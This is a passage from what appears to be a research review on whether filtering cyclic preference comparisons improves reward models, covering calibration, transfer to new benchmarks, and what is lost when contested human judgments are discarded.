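These results have a firmer basis than those for chat models because four of the five benchmarks check answers objectively. HumanEval runs tests on code, and MATH, GSM8K and GAIA have reference answers. Only AlpacaEval relies on a model to judge responses. The gains are small, though. For the pooled judges, they amount to about five of 400 MATH problems, four of 400 GSM8K problems and two or three of HumanEval's 164 problems. The scores are averages of three runs, without error bars. The consistent direction of the gains suggests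 a real effect, but the tests are not independent, because the judges chose among responses from the same model to the same questions.

Arbitrary tie-breaking may also have weakened the baseline. PGED ranks responses by how many others each can reach along the arrows, so responses in the same cyclic group tie, and PGED breaks ties alphabetically. If Hu and colleagues used the same ranking step without removing cycles, the baseline would often have chosen among tied responses this way. They also tested a simpler alternative, which picks the response with the most votes in the pairwise comparisons, but it averaged only 53.73. Poor tie-breaking therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

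Replacing the three small judges with three larger ones raised PGED's average from 56.05 to 60.89, about four times the gain from removing cycles. Adding a fourth small judge to the original three raised the average to 56.39.

Hu and colleagues also used PGED to choose training data. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, used Qwen1.5-14B to generate eight responses to each, and trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to imitate the selected responses through ordinary instruction tuning. An older reward model, built on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, scored the fine-tuned models' responses to prompts from HH-RLHF.

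| Selection method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.07 | 62.37 |
| Random response | 66.14 | 61.30 |
| Longest response | 66.65 | 62.52 |
| ContraSolver | 66.66 | 62.35 |
| PGED | 67.17 | 63.00 |

Hu and colleagues report averages of 62.85 and 63.50 for the last two Mistral entries, but the four subset scores for those entries average 62.35 and 63.00. PGED ranks first by about half a point with either set of averages. For Llama-2-7B, ContraSolver does no better than choosing the longest response.

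This experiment can't show that removing cycles improved the training data, because no version of PGED kept the cycles. PGED also pooled three small models as judges, while ContraSolver used Qwen2-72B alone, so PGED's half-point advantage over ContraSolver could come from pooling.

### Training on comparisons from cycles

ContraSolver's own experiments suggest a different conclusion. The comparison with PGED doesn't test ContraSolver as intended, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to train a chat model with DPO on confident comparisons from cycles, not to pick a single response for imitation.

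In one test, Zhang and colleagues used prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They compared ContraSolver with two versions of DPO, one trained on randomly selected comparisons and the other on the comparisons the model was most confident about. The table gives the share of safe responses on two test sets, SafeEdit and AdvBench.

| Training comparisons | Llama-2, SafeEdit | Llama-2, AdvBench | Vicuna, SafeEdit | Vicuna, AdvBench |
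|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 65.8% | 13.8% | 7.9% |
| Random | 56.2% | 71.9% | 21.8% | 21.2% |
| Most confident | 63.0% | 86.0% | 14.4% | 21.4% |
| ContraSolver | 68.4% | 90.0% | 26.7% | 21.7% |

ContraSolver did best in every column, although its lead for Vicuna on AdvBench is negligible. On SafeEdit, it beat the better alternative by about five points for both models. These rates come from a program that searches each response for set phrases, which is a crude measure of safety because a model could score well by learning stock refusals.

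Zhang and colleagues also report that the models contradicted themselves less after training, which they see as support for resolving contradictions. But the experiment does not support deleting every comparison in a cycle, because the comparisons that helped these models most came from cycles, and a filter like the win-count rule in *ELSPR* would discard many of them. One possible explanation is that cycles tend to occur on prompts where the model is unsure, and a model has more to learn from those than from prompts it already handles consistently.

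## Is a reward model trained on cleaned comparisons better calibrated?

Training on cleaned comparisons probably doesn't make a reward model better calibrated if the aim is to match how often people prefer each response, but the evidence is indirect. Four projects from 2026 measured the calibration of reward models, but none tested cycle filtering. The nearest controlled comparisons come from image and text classifiers, which became overconfident on contested examples when split votes were replaced with a single majority label.

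### What should a predicted probability match?

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A test set might record one annotator's choice, the majority vote, or the share of annotators who prefer each response. If it records the share, or the choice of an annotator picked at random, the best prediction is a 60% preference for A, because 60% of such choices will favor A over many similar pairs. If it records the majority vote, the best prediction is 100%, because the majority always favors A.

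Now suppose that filtering the training data raises the model's prediction for these pairs from 60% to 75%, the kind of overconfidence that theory predicts. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the target:

| Target | Error before filtering | Error after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| One random annotator's choice | 0 | 0.15 |
| Share of annotators | 0 | 0.15 |
| Majority vote | 0.40 | 0.25 |

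The right target depends on why annotators disagree. If the prompt is an arithmetic problem, the minority has probably made a mistake, and the majority vote is a better guide to the correct answer. For open-ended requests, the share of annotators who prefer A is more useful because it estimates how likely a new user is to prefer A. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, where experts can reasonably disagree.

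Shares based on a few annotators are noisy, however. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) shows that this noise adds a fixed amount to a model's expected squared error. If the true share is q and n annotators judge the pair, it adds q(1−q)/n. With a true share of 70% and four annotators, that is 0.053, whereas a prediction that is off by 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025. The noise affects every model equally, so it doesn't bias a comparison on the same test pairs, but it makes small differences hard to detect.

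Some researchers use "calibration" differently. *CHARM* (2025) adjusts a reward model so that the win rates it implies between language models match those from Chatbot Arena. A reward model could match those win rates and still be overconfident about individual pairs of responses.

### How well calibrated are reward models now?

Recent measurements range from under 3% to almost 27%, but they aren't directly comparable. The figures below come from *RewardUQ*, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) and *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

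| Model | Test | Compared with | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in *RewardUQ* | RewardBench | One label per pair | Typically below 10% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no reward training | RewardBench | Quality tier of each response | 26.72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinal training | RewardBench | Quality tier of each response | 10.62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinal training plus tier labels | RewardBench | Quality tier of each response | 5.18% |
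| WildReward | RM-Bench, normal difficulty | One label per pair | 2.76% |
| ArmoRM, an older 8-billion-parameter model | RM-Bench, normal difficulty | One label per pair | 8.81% |

*RewardUQ* started from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and used three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. Its four methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty were about equally well calibrated. Model size and the choice of starting model had the largest effect on overall performance, which combined accuracy with confidence. The smallest models mostly predicted probabilities close to 50% and were slightly overconfident otherwise. *RewardUQ* had already excluded settings with a calibration error above 5% on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, so its results describe models selected partly for good calibration.

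The ordinal model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, instead of a single score. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Training on about 130,000 preference pairs cut the calibration error from 26.72% to 10.62%. The researchers then added labels marking responses as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to put most of its probability on the matching ratings (7–9, 4–6 or 1–3). This halved the error to 5.18%.

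Accuracy in the calibration test rose from 81.0% to 90.9%, but the test used the same three tiers as the added labels, so this gain may not extend to pairwise preferences. On RewardBench's usual task of choosing the better response, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. The improvement in calibration also came from adding information, whereas a filter removes it.

Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on 186,000 responses from real conversations. A language model assigned each response one of four satisfaction levels, inferred from the user's next message. To measure calibration, the team first fitted Platt scaling on half the test data. This correction multiplies each score gap by one constant and adds another before converting the result to a probability. The calibration error on the other half was 2.76%. That figure measures how well the scores can be calibrated with labels from the same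 benchmark, and the error before this correction may be much larger.

The team also dropped responses with ambiguous feedback before training, but did not measure how this affected calibration. Another experiment tested the effect of correcting 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, where users had complained about a justified refusal. Without the corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts that call for a refusal and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts that call for a helpful answer. The corrected labels all had the same kind of error, so they affected a whole class of prompts. The comparisons deleted by a cycle filter might also affect a whole class of prompts.

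*Calibrated Preference Learning* tested existing Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2. For each prompt, it converted the scores of four responses into probabilities that each was the best, then compared these probabilities with the one correct answer. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for math and precise instruction following. The conversion to probabilities is worth checking, because the appendix divides each reward by the sum of the four rewards, which is right only if they are already exponentiated Bradley-Terry scores.

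Even if accuracy and calibration are correlated across models, a change to the training data may not improve both. Filtering barely changed how often generative judges agreed with people, and it can make a scalar model more confident without changing any of its choices. All four projects also compared predictions with a single answer or quality tier per item. A model could become overconfident about contested items and still do well on a benchmark that contains few of them.

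### Majority votes, soft labels and smoothing

Experiments that change only the labels show the effect of discarding disagreement more clearly. Tao and colleagues began with an artificial dataset of three clusters of points. Two had clear labels, while annotators split 70 to 30 on the cluster between them. The team trained a small neural network on the majority labels, then used majority labels again to correct its confidence with temperature scaling.

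The calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the annotators' actual split. The chosen temperature of 0.62 made every prediction more confident. Two other correction methods gave almost the same result, so the problem was the labels, not the choice of method.

They found a similar pattern on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used half of the 3,113 examples to fit a temperature for each of two text classifiers. On the other half, they measured calibration against the "soft label", which is the full split of the annotators' answers, such as 70% to 30%, instead of the most common answer alone.

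| Labels used to fit the temperature | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 27.79% | 35.97% |
| Majority votes | 10.55% | 11.63% |
| Smoothed majority votes | 4.16% | 2.65% |
| One random annotation per example | 2.82% | 3.20% |
| Soft labels | 3.22% | 3.45% |

Accuracy is the same in every row. One random label per example worked as well as 100, because errors in individual labels average out over the dataset. This result is especially relevant to preference data, which often has only one label per pair. But the labels have to be a random sample of people's judgments, and they no longer are once a filter has removed some of them for conflicting with others.

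These results suggest that deleting comparisons to remove cycles may make calibration worse. Taking a majority vote has the same effect on the target as deleting every dissenting label. A cycle filter deletes fewer labels but moves the target in the same direction, because upsets, where the weaker response wins, are more likely than other results to be part of a cycle.

For down-weighting, the implication depends on which labels lose weight. If a fraction q of annotators prefer A and only the dissenting labels receive a reduced weight w, the best prediction becomes

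$$\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)}$$

If people prefer one response 70% of the time, halving the weight of the dissenting labels raises the best prediction to 82%, and deleting them raises it to 100%. Down-weighting all of the pair's labels equally preserves the split, so the best prediction stays at 70%. The model can still be somewhat overconfident, because the pair has less influence on the parameters it shares with other pairs. When each pair has only one label, a developer can't tell which labels are dissenting, and down-weighting based on cycles tends to reduce the weight of dissenting labels more than that of others.

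Label smoothing works in the other direction, by making every target less certain. Tao and colleagues set the amount of smoothing from the classifier's average confidence in the majority label. With two options and an average confidence of 80%, their formula would change every target from 100% to 90%. Pairs that split annotators evenly get the same target as pairs on which they all agree, so smoothing can correct average overconfidence but can't identify contested pairs. It helped here because the classifiers were already badly overconfident. If noisy labels had made a reward model underconfident, smoothing would make the underconfidence worse and filtering might help.

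These experiments adjusted classifiers after training rather than retraining them on different labels. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) raises the same concern about training on majority votes, which may give hate-speech classifiers unjustified confidence.

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight scalar reward models on soft labels. They built the models from Llama-3-8B and trained each new one to correct the remaining error. Each model casts a weighted vote for the response it scores higher, and the votes are meant to split as the annotators did. Across the four datasets used, the average share of annotators on the majority side ranged from 63% to 84%. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single model could achieve by voting for one response in each pair.

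That supports keeping vote shares, but the baseline is weak for judging ordinary reward models. When a fraction q of annotators are in the majority, a model that always gives the majority's choice a probability of 100% has a squared error of (1−q)². Predicting 50% for every pair gives (q−0.5)², which is smaller whenever q is below 75%. A Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% for a 60% preference, so it doesn't have this limitation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much soft labels would improve a Bradley-Terry model, or how much filtering would harm one.

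Standard training may already lose much of the information about annotator disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, and found that models giving a single score predicted similar rewards whether or not annotators agreed. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards could identify divisive responses. Deleting contested pairs would leave distributional models with few examples of disagreement to learn from, and down-weighting those pairs would weaken the same signal. Filtering may harm single-score models less, because they already distinguish contested pairs poorly.

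*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights data from mixed sources to train Bradley-Terry reward models for particular target datasets, and reports that this works on real human preferences. Some comparisons therefore plausibly deserve less weight than others, but a comparison can be unhelpful for a target dataset without being part of a cycle.

### How a filtered test set can create a gain

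An otherwise well-run experiment can give the wrong answer if researchers clean the test set along with the training set. Suppose a model always predicts a 90% chance that people will prefer the response it scores higher. In a test set of 100 pairs, 90% of people prefer that response on 80 pairs, and people split evenly on the other 20. If cleaning removes the 20 evenly split pairs, the model's calibration error is zero. Across all 100 pairs, people agree with the model 82% of the time, so its error is 0.08.

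Two other models make the same choices as this one. One always predicts 82%, as a model might after training on all the data without learning which pairs are contested. The other predicts 90% on the clear pairs and 50% on the contested ones. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and each person's choice, counted as 1 or 0.

| Prediction | Calibration error, 80 clear pairs | Calibration error, all 100 pairs | Brier score, all 100 pairs |
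|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.154 |
| Always 82% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.148 |
| 90% on clear pairs, 50% on contested pairs | 0 | 0 | 0.122 |

If filtering the training data raises a model's confidence from 82% to 90%, its calibration error falls from 0.08 to zero on a filtered test set but rises from zero to 0.08 on the full test set. Accuracy would also appear to improve, from 82% on all the pairs to 90% on the clear ones, even though the model makes the same choices.

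Calibration error on all 100 pairs is the same for the model that always predicts 82% and the one that recognizes contested pairs. Their Brier scores differ, but the Brier score also falls when researchers remove contested pairs from the test set. For the model that always predicts 90%, it drops from 0.154 to 0.090 even though the model hasn't changed.

A cycle filter may distort the clear pairs too. With one label for each of the 80 pairs, about 72 labels agree with the model and 8 don't. If the filter deletes 4 of the 8, agreement rises to 72 out of 76, or 95%. A model trained on data filtered the same way would learn to predict about 95% and look perfectly calibrated on the filtered labels, even though people agree with it only 90% of the time.

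Researchers can avoid these distortions by leaving the test set unfiltered. One label per pair from a randomly chosen annotator is enough to detect overconfidence on average, but detecting it on contested pairs requires several labels per pair.

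## Do the gains carry over to new prompts, annotators and benchmarks?

Training on cleaner comparisons has improved scalar reward models on several benchmarks at once, so the gains from removing bad labels can carry over to new data. However, the four projects that showed this selected comparisons using human checks or reward-model scores, not cycles alone, so cycle filtering would probably bring smaller gains. None of the projects measured calibration error.

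### Why filtering could help or hurt

Filtering may help because a network can memorize wrong labels and then make related mistakes on new prompts. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) measured this damage by flipping labels at random before training scalar reward models with 3 billion parameters. When they trained on Skywork-Reward, a set of 80,000 comparisons, accuracy on RewardBench was 83.9% with the original labels, 69.4% with 20% flipped and 60.6% with 40% flipped. With unlimited data, these flips would not change which response a model prefers, so the size of the drop suggests that the model was fitting individual errors. The drop was much smaller when they trained on HH-RLHF, where flipping 40% of the labels lowered RewardBench accuracy from 66.5% to 64.4%.

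Filtering may hurt because it changes which pairs the model sees. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this matters whenever Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce people's preferences. Suppose the training responses come from some mix, such as the outputs of one chat model, in which response $y'$ has share $\pi(y')$. With unlimited data, the rule that each response's expected wins equal its observed wins becomes

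$$\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,\sigma(r_y - r_{y'}) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

for every response $y$ in the mix, where $P(y \succ y')$ is how often people prefer $y$ to $y'$. These averages can match even if the scores are wrong about particular pairs. Now make one opponent more common, and choose an opponent for which the model's prediction is wrong. That error counts for more in the average, so the old scores no longer satisfy the equation and the best-fitting scores must change. If the scores were right about every pair, changing the mix would make no difference.

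In the medical example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. If the three answers are equally common, their scores are equal. If half the sampled answers are B and a quarter each are A and C, the best-fitting scores rank them A, B, C. If half are C instead, the order becomes B, C, A, so A moves from first to last even though nobody's preferences have changed.

This is a problem for transfer because a reward model often scores a different mix of responses than it was trained on. In reinforcement learning, the mix shifts as the chat model improves. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers have to retrain the reward model with each new round of data collection, whereas a model that takes both responses as input can ideally keep what it has learned.

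Cycle filtering doesn't remove this dependence and can make the errors larger. Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of all three medical answers and deletes the comparisons between A and C. The model then gives A an 80% chance of beating C. In a new mix where half the answers are C, people would prefer A to a randomly drawn answer 46% of the time, counting A against itself as a tie. The filtered model predicts 69% and the unfiltered model 50%.

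Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether the cycles are errors. The theorem doesn't establish how much accuracy real reward models lose this way, and Munos and colleagues did not measure the loss.

### Human checks on 40 million comparisons

The largest of the four curation projects produced Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar reward models. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first stage, human annotators checked labels using search engines and language models. Language models then labeled more comparisons after seeing similar examples that people had checked. The team repeated this for eight rounds, each time looking for comparisons similar to ones the current reward model had gotten wrong.

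The second stage was automatic and used two reward models, a "gold" model trained only on human-checked labels and the best model from the first stage. The main rule kept a comparison if the gold model agreed with its label and either the other reward model or a group of language-model judges did too.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues say the curation process targets cycles and near ties. They expect cycles to appear as conflicting labels across similar prompts and responses, which is a looser idea than a cycle among responses to one prompt. They don't report how many cycles the data contained before or after curation.

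The table compares the resulting 8-billion-parameter model with an earlier Skywork model built on the same Llama model, and with INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model that had been the best open reward model on average. Benchmark scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Main content | Earlier Skywork, 8B | INF-ORM, 70B | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 93.1 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
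| RewardBench 2 | Harder prompts, several responses each | 71.8 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 62.2 | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Answers that a program or key can check | 62.5 | 64.4 | 83.4 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 66.6 | 70.5 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | Small errors and differences in style | 64.7 | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | Difficult questions with correct answers | 62.9 | 70.2 | 80.0 |
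| Average | | 69.1 | 73.8 | 85.8 |

The new model is better on every benchmark, which is strong evidence that its advantage isn't specific to one test. But it was also trained on far more data than its predecessor. The starting model matters too, since training Qwen3-8B on the same 26 million comparisons gave an average score of only 79.3.

Experiments on an earlier version of the data separate some of these causes. After eight rounds, a model trained on the raw comparisons scored 72.2. Filtering by language models and a reward model raised the score to 74.2 without human guidance and to 79.0 with it. Adding the discarded comparisons with their labels reversed raised it further to 83.0.

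A cycle filter also works without human guidance, checking existing labels only against one another. The two-point gain from automatic filtering is therefore probably a better guide to its benefits than the seven-point gain from human-guided filtering. In another experiment, annotators' checks raised the average score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, including web searches and other tools. Much of the benefit therefore came from new information about which response was better, and a cycle filter adds no such information.

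The gain from reversing labels suggests that many discarded comparisons were mistakes, since reversing the labels of evenly contested pairs probably wouldn't help. People also agreed with 92% of the reversed labels in a sample, and with 86% of the labels that the second stage kept. In small sets of responses, cycles alone are a much less reliable guide to which labels are wrong. However, Liu and colleagues caution that some discarded comparisons were correct or useful, and that the reversed ones may include judgments that few people share.

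### A filter that leaves no cycles

The experiment closest to cycle filtering comes from *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a training set and a benchmark for Chinese reward models. To build the training set, CheemsPreference, the team collected about 28,000 user prompts with five or more responses each and had GPT-4o compare every pair of responses. GPT-4o's judgments sometimes formed cycles. The team then trained a reward model on a smaller set of human labels and used it to filter those judgments. Because the reward model gives each response a single score, it always ranks responses consistently, and the judgments that agree with its ranking can't form a cycle.

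Wen and colleagues trained scalar reward models with 72 billion parameters on different versions of the data. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, which is in English, and on the two halves of CheemsBench, the team's own benchmark.

| Training data | RewardBench | Prompts from public datasets | Prompts from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o verdicts, unfiltered | 82.2% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
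| GPT-4o verdicts, filtered | 90.9% | 83.7% | 82.1% |
| Human labels only | 89.7% | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| All data, fully processed | 91.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% |

Filtering improved accuracy by 6 to 9 points on all three tests, including the one in another language. Among the studies covered here, this is the best result for a scalar reward model trained on a cycle-free dataset, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing cycles. The filter also deleted verdicts outside any cycle if the human-trained model disagreed with them. To break cycles, it used human judgments to decide which verdict to drop, and an ordinary cycle filter doesn't have that information.

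A model trained on the human set alone (third row) did about as well as one trained on the filtered verdicts, even though the human set had about 38,000 comparisons, roughly a ninth as many as the GPT-4o set. Much of the filter's benefit may therefore have come from information already in the human labels. A fairer test would break the same cycles without using the human-trained model, then compare the results with those from deleting an equal number of verdicts at random.

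### Selecting comparisons by a model's confidence

The other two projects use reward models to find doubtful labels. Zhang and colleagues train two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the comparisons with the labels it gives the highest probability, and the other model trains on them. This is meant to stop a model from reinforcing its own mistakes. Both models also train on easier comparisons before harder ones.

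The results below are for training data with no added errors.

| Training set | Test set | Standard training | Two-model filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1% | 72.4% |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5% | 77.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9% | 86.2% |

The gains were larger on RewardBench than on each dataset's own test set. One likely reason is that the test labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels, which limits a good model's measured accuracy. On two other benchmarks, RMB and RM-Bench, the gains ranged from 1.7 to 6.4 points.

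The changes in accuracy varied widely between kinds of prompts, which the averages don't show. With HH-RLHF, nearly all of the improvement on RewardBench came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 63.6% to 82.3%. With UltraFeedback, reasoning accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.3%, but safety accuracy fell from 68.7% to 56.3%. Apparently, a filter that discards examples that are hard to fit can remove most of the useful examples of one kind of judgment.

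Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a simpler rule in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They train a reward model on all the data, keep the comparisons with the largest score gaps, and train a new reward model on those. They report that accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed about the same while "calibrated accuracy" rose. Calibrated accuracy is the average probability that the model gives to the response people chose, so despite its name, it doesn't show whether the model is calibrated.

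A model can raise that average by becoming overconfident. Suppose a model predicts 70% for the response it prefers and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and it gives the chosen response an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Tripling its scores raises its predictions to 93% and the average to 67%, but it is still right only 70% of the time. Filtering would produce the reported result if it widened the score gaps, so the result is not evidence of better calibration.

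Lin and colleagues also used the reward models to train chat models. GPT-4 then compared the chat models' answers with the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate was 80.1% with all the data, 80.5% with the best random selection and 89.8% with the best filtered selection, which kept 60% of the comparisons. The other two chat models also improved, but performance generally declined when the filter kept less than half the data. The test prompts came from HH-RLHF too, so these results provide little evidence of transfer.

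Neither project tests cycle filtering. HH-RLHF and the version of UltraFeedback that Zhang and colleagues used both have one pair of responses per prompt, so a cycle filter would have left them unchanged.

### Clear winners in training and in testing

A high score on RewardBench does not guarantee a high score on other benchmarks. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter model called QRM-Gemma scored 94.4 on RewardBench but only 52.3 on PPE Preference, where guessing would score 50. ArmoRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench and RM-Mistral-7B scored 80.4%, but RM-Mistral-7B did better when Wen and colleagues tested both on CheemsBench. It scored 72.1% on public prompts and 70.0% on user prompts, compared with 71.5% and 67.7% for ArmoRM.

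The same problem affects the choice of training data. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model with the best RewardBench score (88.1) averaged 67.3 over all seven benchmarks, while the model with the best average (69.4) scored 84.2 on RewardBench. A model trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored best on PPE Preference, which also consists of Arena votes, but averaged only 61.7. A developer who picks a filter by its score on one benchmark could easily pick the wrong filter.

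Several benchmarks together can still favor filtering if they all consist of clear cases. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench mostly pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and RM-Bench inserts errors into otherwise similar responses. Liu and colleagues found strong preference signals in several test sets, though they give no figures. They suggest this could be why clean training data improves benchmark scores so much. Their own annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded pairs they couldn't judge.

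CheemsBench shows how a benchmark can leave out contested pairs even when people label all the data. Annotators made five overlapping three-way comparisons of five responses to each prompt. If the results formed a cycle, an algorithm merged the responses involved into a tie. This avoids guessing which judgment was wrong, but the benchmark doesn't score ties. With ten pairs per prompt, its 2,492 prompts have 24,920 possible pairs, of which it scores 17,600. The other 29% include ordinary ties as well as merged cycles, and a model could be badly overconfident on all of them without lowering its score.

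RewardBench 2 has six categories, including one for ties, in which several answers are equally good. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored below INF-ORM only on ties, at 81.2 against 86.2. Training on clear cases might have lowered its score, but INF-ORM is also almost nine times as large, and an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored only 74.1 on ties.

PPE Preference is an important exception to the pattern because it uses votes from ordinary users, and many of those votes were presumably between responses of similar quality. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 15 points higher on this benchmark than the earlier model in the table, so its advantage is not limited to questions with a correct answer.

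### New prompts, new generators and new annotators

The evidence is strongest for new prompts. Wen and colleagues found that filtering raised accuracy on both user prompts and prompts from public datasets. Their training data was Chinese, and accuracy also rose on an English benchmark. *ELSPR* also reports gains on new prompts, but mainly in the consistency of generative judges.

The most relevant results on new response generators come from reinforcement learning, where the chat model's responses change as it trains. Liu and colleagues trained chat models with rewards from different reward models and averaged each chat model's scores on four chat benchmarks. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 before this training. Training with an older Skywork reward model lowered its average to 31.6, while training with Skywork-Reward-V2 raised it to 40.9. Qwen2.5-7B started at 40.0 and rose to 45.9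 with the older reward model and 52.3 with Skywork-Reward-V2.

The new reward model clearly performed better when the source of the responses changed. However, its training data came from more than 40 collections with responses from many language models, and that variety may explain the result better than filtering does. None of the four curation projects tested the argument of Munos and colleagues. That would require training reward models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same comparisons, then scoring responses from a generator whose outputs appear in neither version.

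The evidence is weakest for new annotators. Skywork-Reward-V2 matched human preferences on 81.2% of comparisons in a private test set, versus 74.3% for GPT-4o, but Liu and colleagues don't say whether the annotators were different from those who checked the training data. Fewer than 20 people checked that data, using guidelines that the team says may not capture minority preferences. Wen and colleagues used 29 professional annotators, who discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. The InstructGPT team's test on held-out labelers involved no filtering.

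Whether filtering helps with a new group should depend on how united that group is. Suppose 70% of the original annotators prefer a short answer, and filtering raises the model's prediction from 70% to 80%. The error then shrinks from 20 points to 10 for a new group in which 90% prefer the short answer, but grows from 20 points to 30 for a group that is evenly split.

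## What is lost when contested comparisons are discarded?

Deleting one comparison from a cycle caused by real disagreement can replace a three-way split with a single group's ranking, and it removes evidence about what people disagree on. If the cycle comes from a language-model judge contradicting itself, the deletion doesn't override anyone's preference. The loss therefore depends mostly on who made the comparisons and why they conflict, which often can't be determined from anonymous votes.

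### Whom a deletion overrides

Suppose the three annotators in the medical example are instead three groups of equal size, one favoring accuracy, one clarity and one brevity. Two thirds of the annotators then support each preference in the cycle, and deleting any one of the three comparisons breaks the cycle.

| Deleted comparison | Order that remains | Group with exactly this ranking | Groups overridden on the deleted pair |
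|---|---|---|---|
| C beats A | A, B, C | Accuracy | Clarity and brevity |
| A beats B | B, C, A | Clarity | Accuracy and brevity |
| B beats C | C, A, B | Brevity | Accuracy and clarity |

If the filter deletes "C beats A", the reward model agrees with the accuracy group on every pair and ranks A above C, even though two thirds of the annotators prefer C. The majorities are equally large and there is only one cycle, so the graph gives no reason to delete this comparison rather than either of the other two. The choice depends on a tie-breaking rule, such as the order of the responses in a file.

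Suppose two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, with the same number of votes on each pair. Any strict ranking of the three answers contradicts at least one majority, but a scalar reward model can score them equally. When fitted to all the votes, it does so and predicts a 50% chance that people prefer C to A, when the true figure is 67%. If a filter deletes the votes between C and A, the model predicts 20%, and its error on that pair grows from 17 percentage points to 47.

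The deleted votes also carry information about the size of each group. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that people who rank a response first will vote for it in every pair, so their share of the population can't exceed the response's lowest vote share in any pair. They use these upper bounds to set how often a chat model gives each response, aiming to represent each group roughly in proportion to its size. They call this population-proportional alignment.

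In the medical example, each answer's worst result is one third, so the chat model would give each answer a third of the time, which matches the groups exactly. If a filter deletes the votes between A and C, A's worst remaining result is two thirds, against B. Under the same rule, the model would then give A half of the time and B and C a quarter each.

The bounds fit this well only because they happen to add up to 1. With ten responses, Kim and colleagues show that no method using pairwise votes alone can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its proportional share. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional rule's picks beat a random film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for picks that maximized a Bradley-Terry reward. However, the reward-maximizing rule never recommended some people's favorites.

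### What people disagree about

These losses would matter little if most disagreements were mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* examined two datasets with several votes per pair. The votes diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. The researchers then labeled samples of the diverging pairs by hand to find the causes. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

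| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Even the last row includes more than annotators' mistakes, because people can notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters. Both datasets have two responses per prompt, so the figures describe split votes, not cycles. But if cycles among human judgments have similar causes, filtering them out would mostly delete disagreements about style and about what the user wanted.

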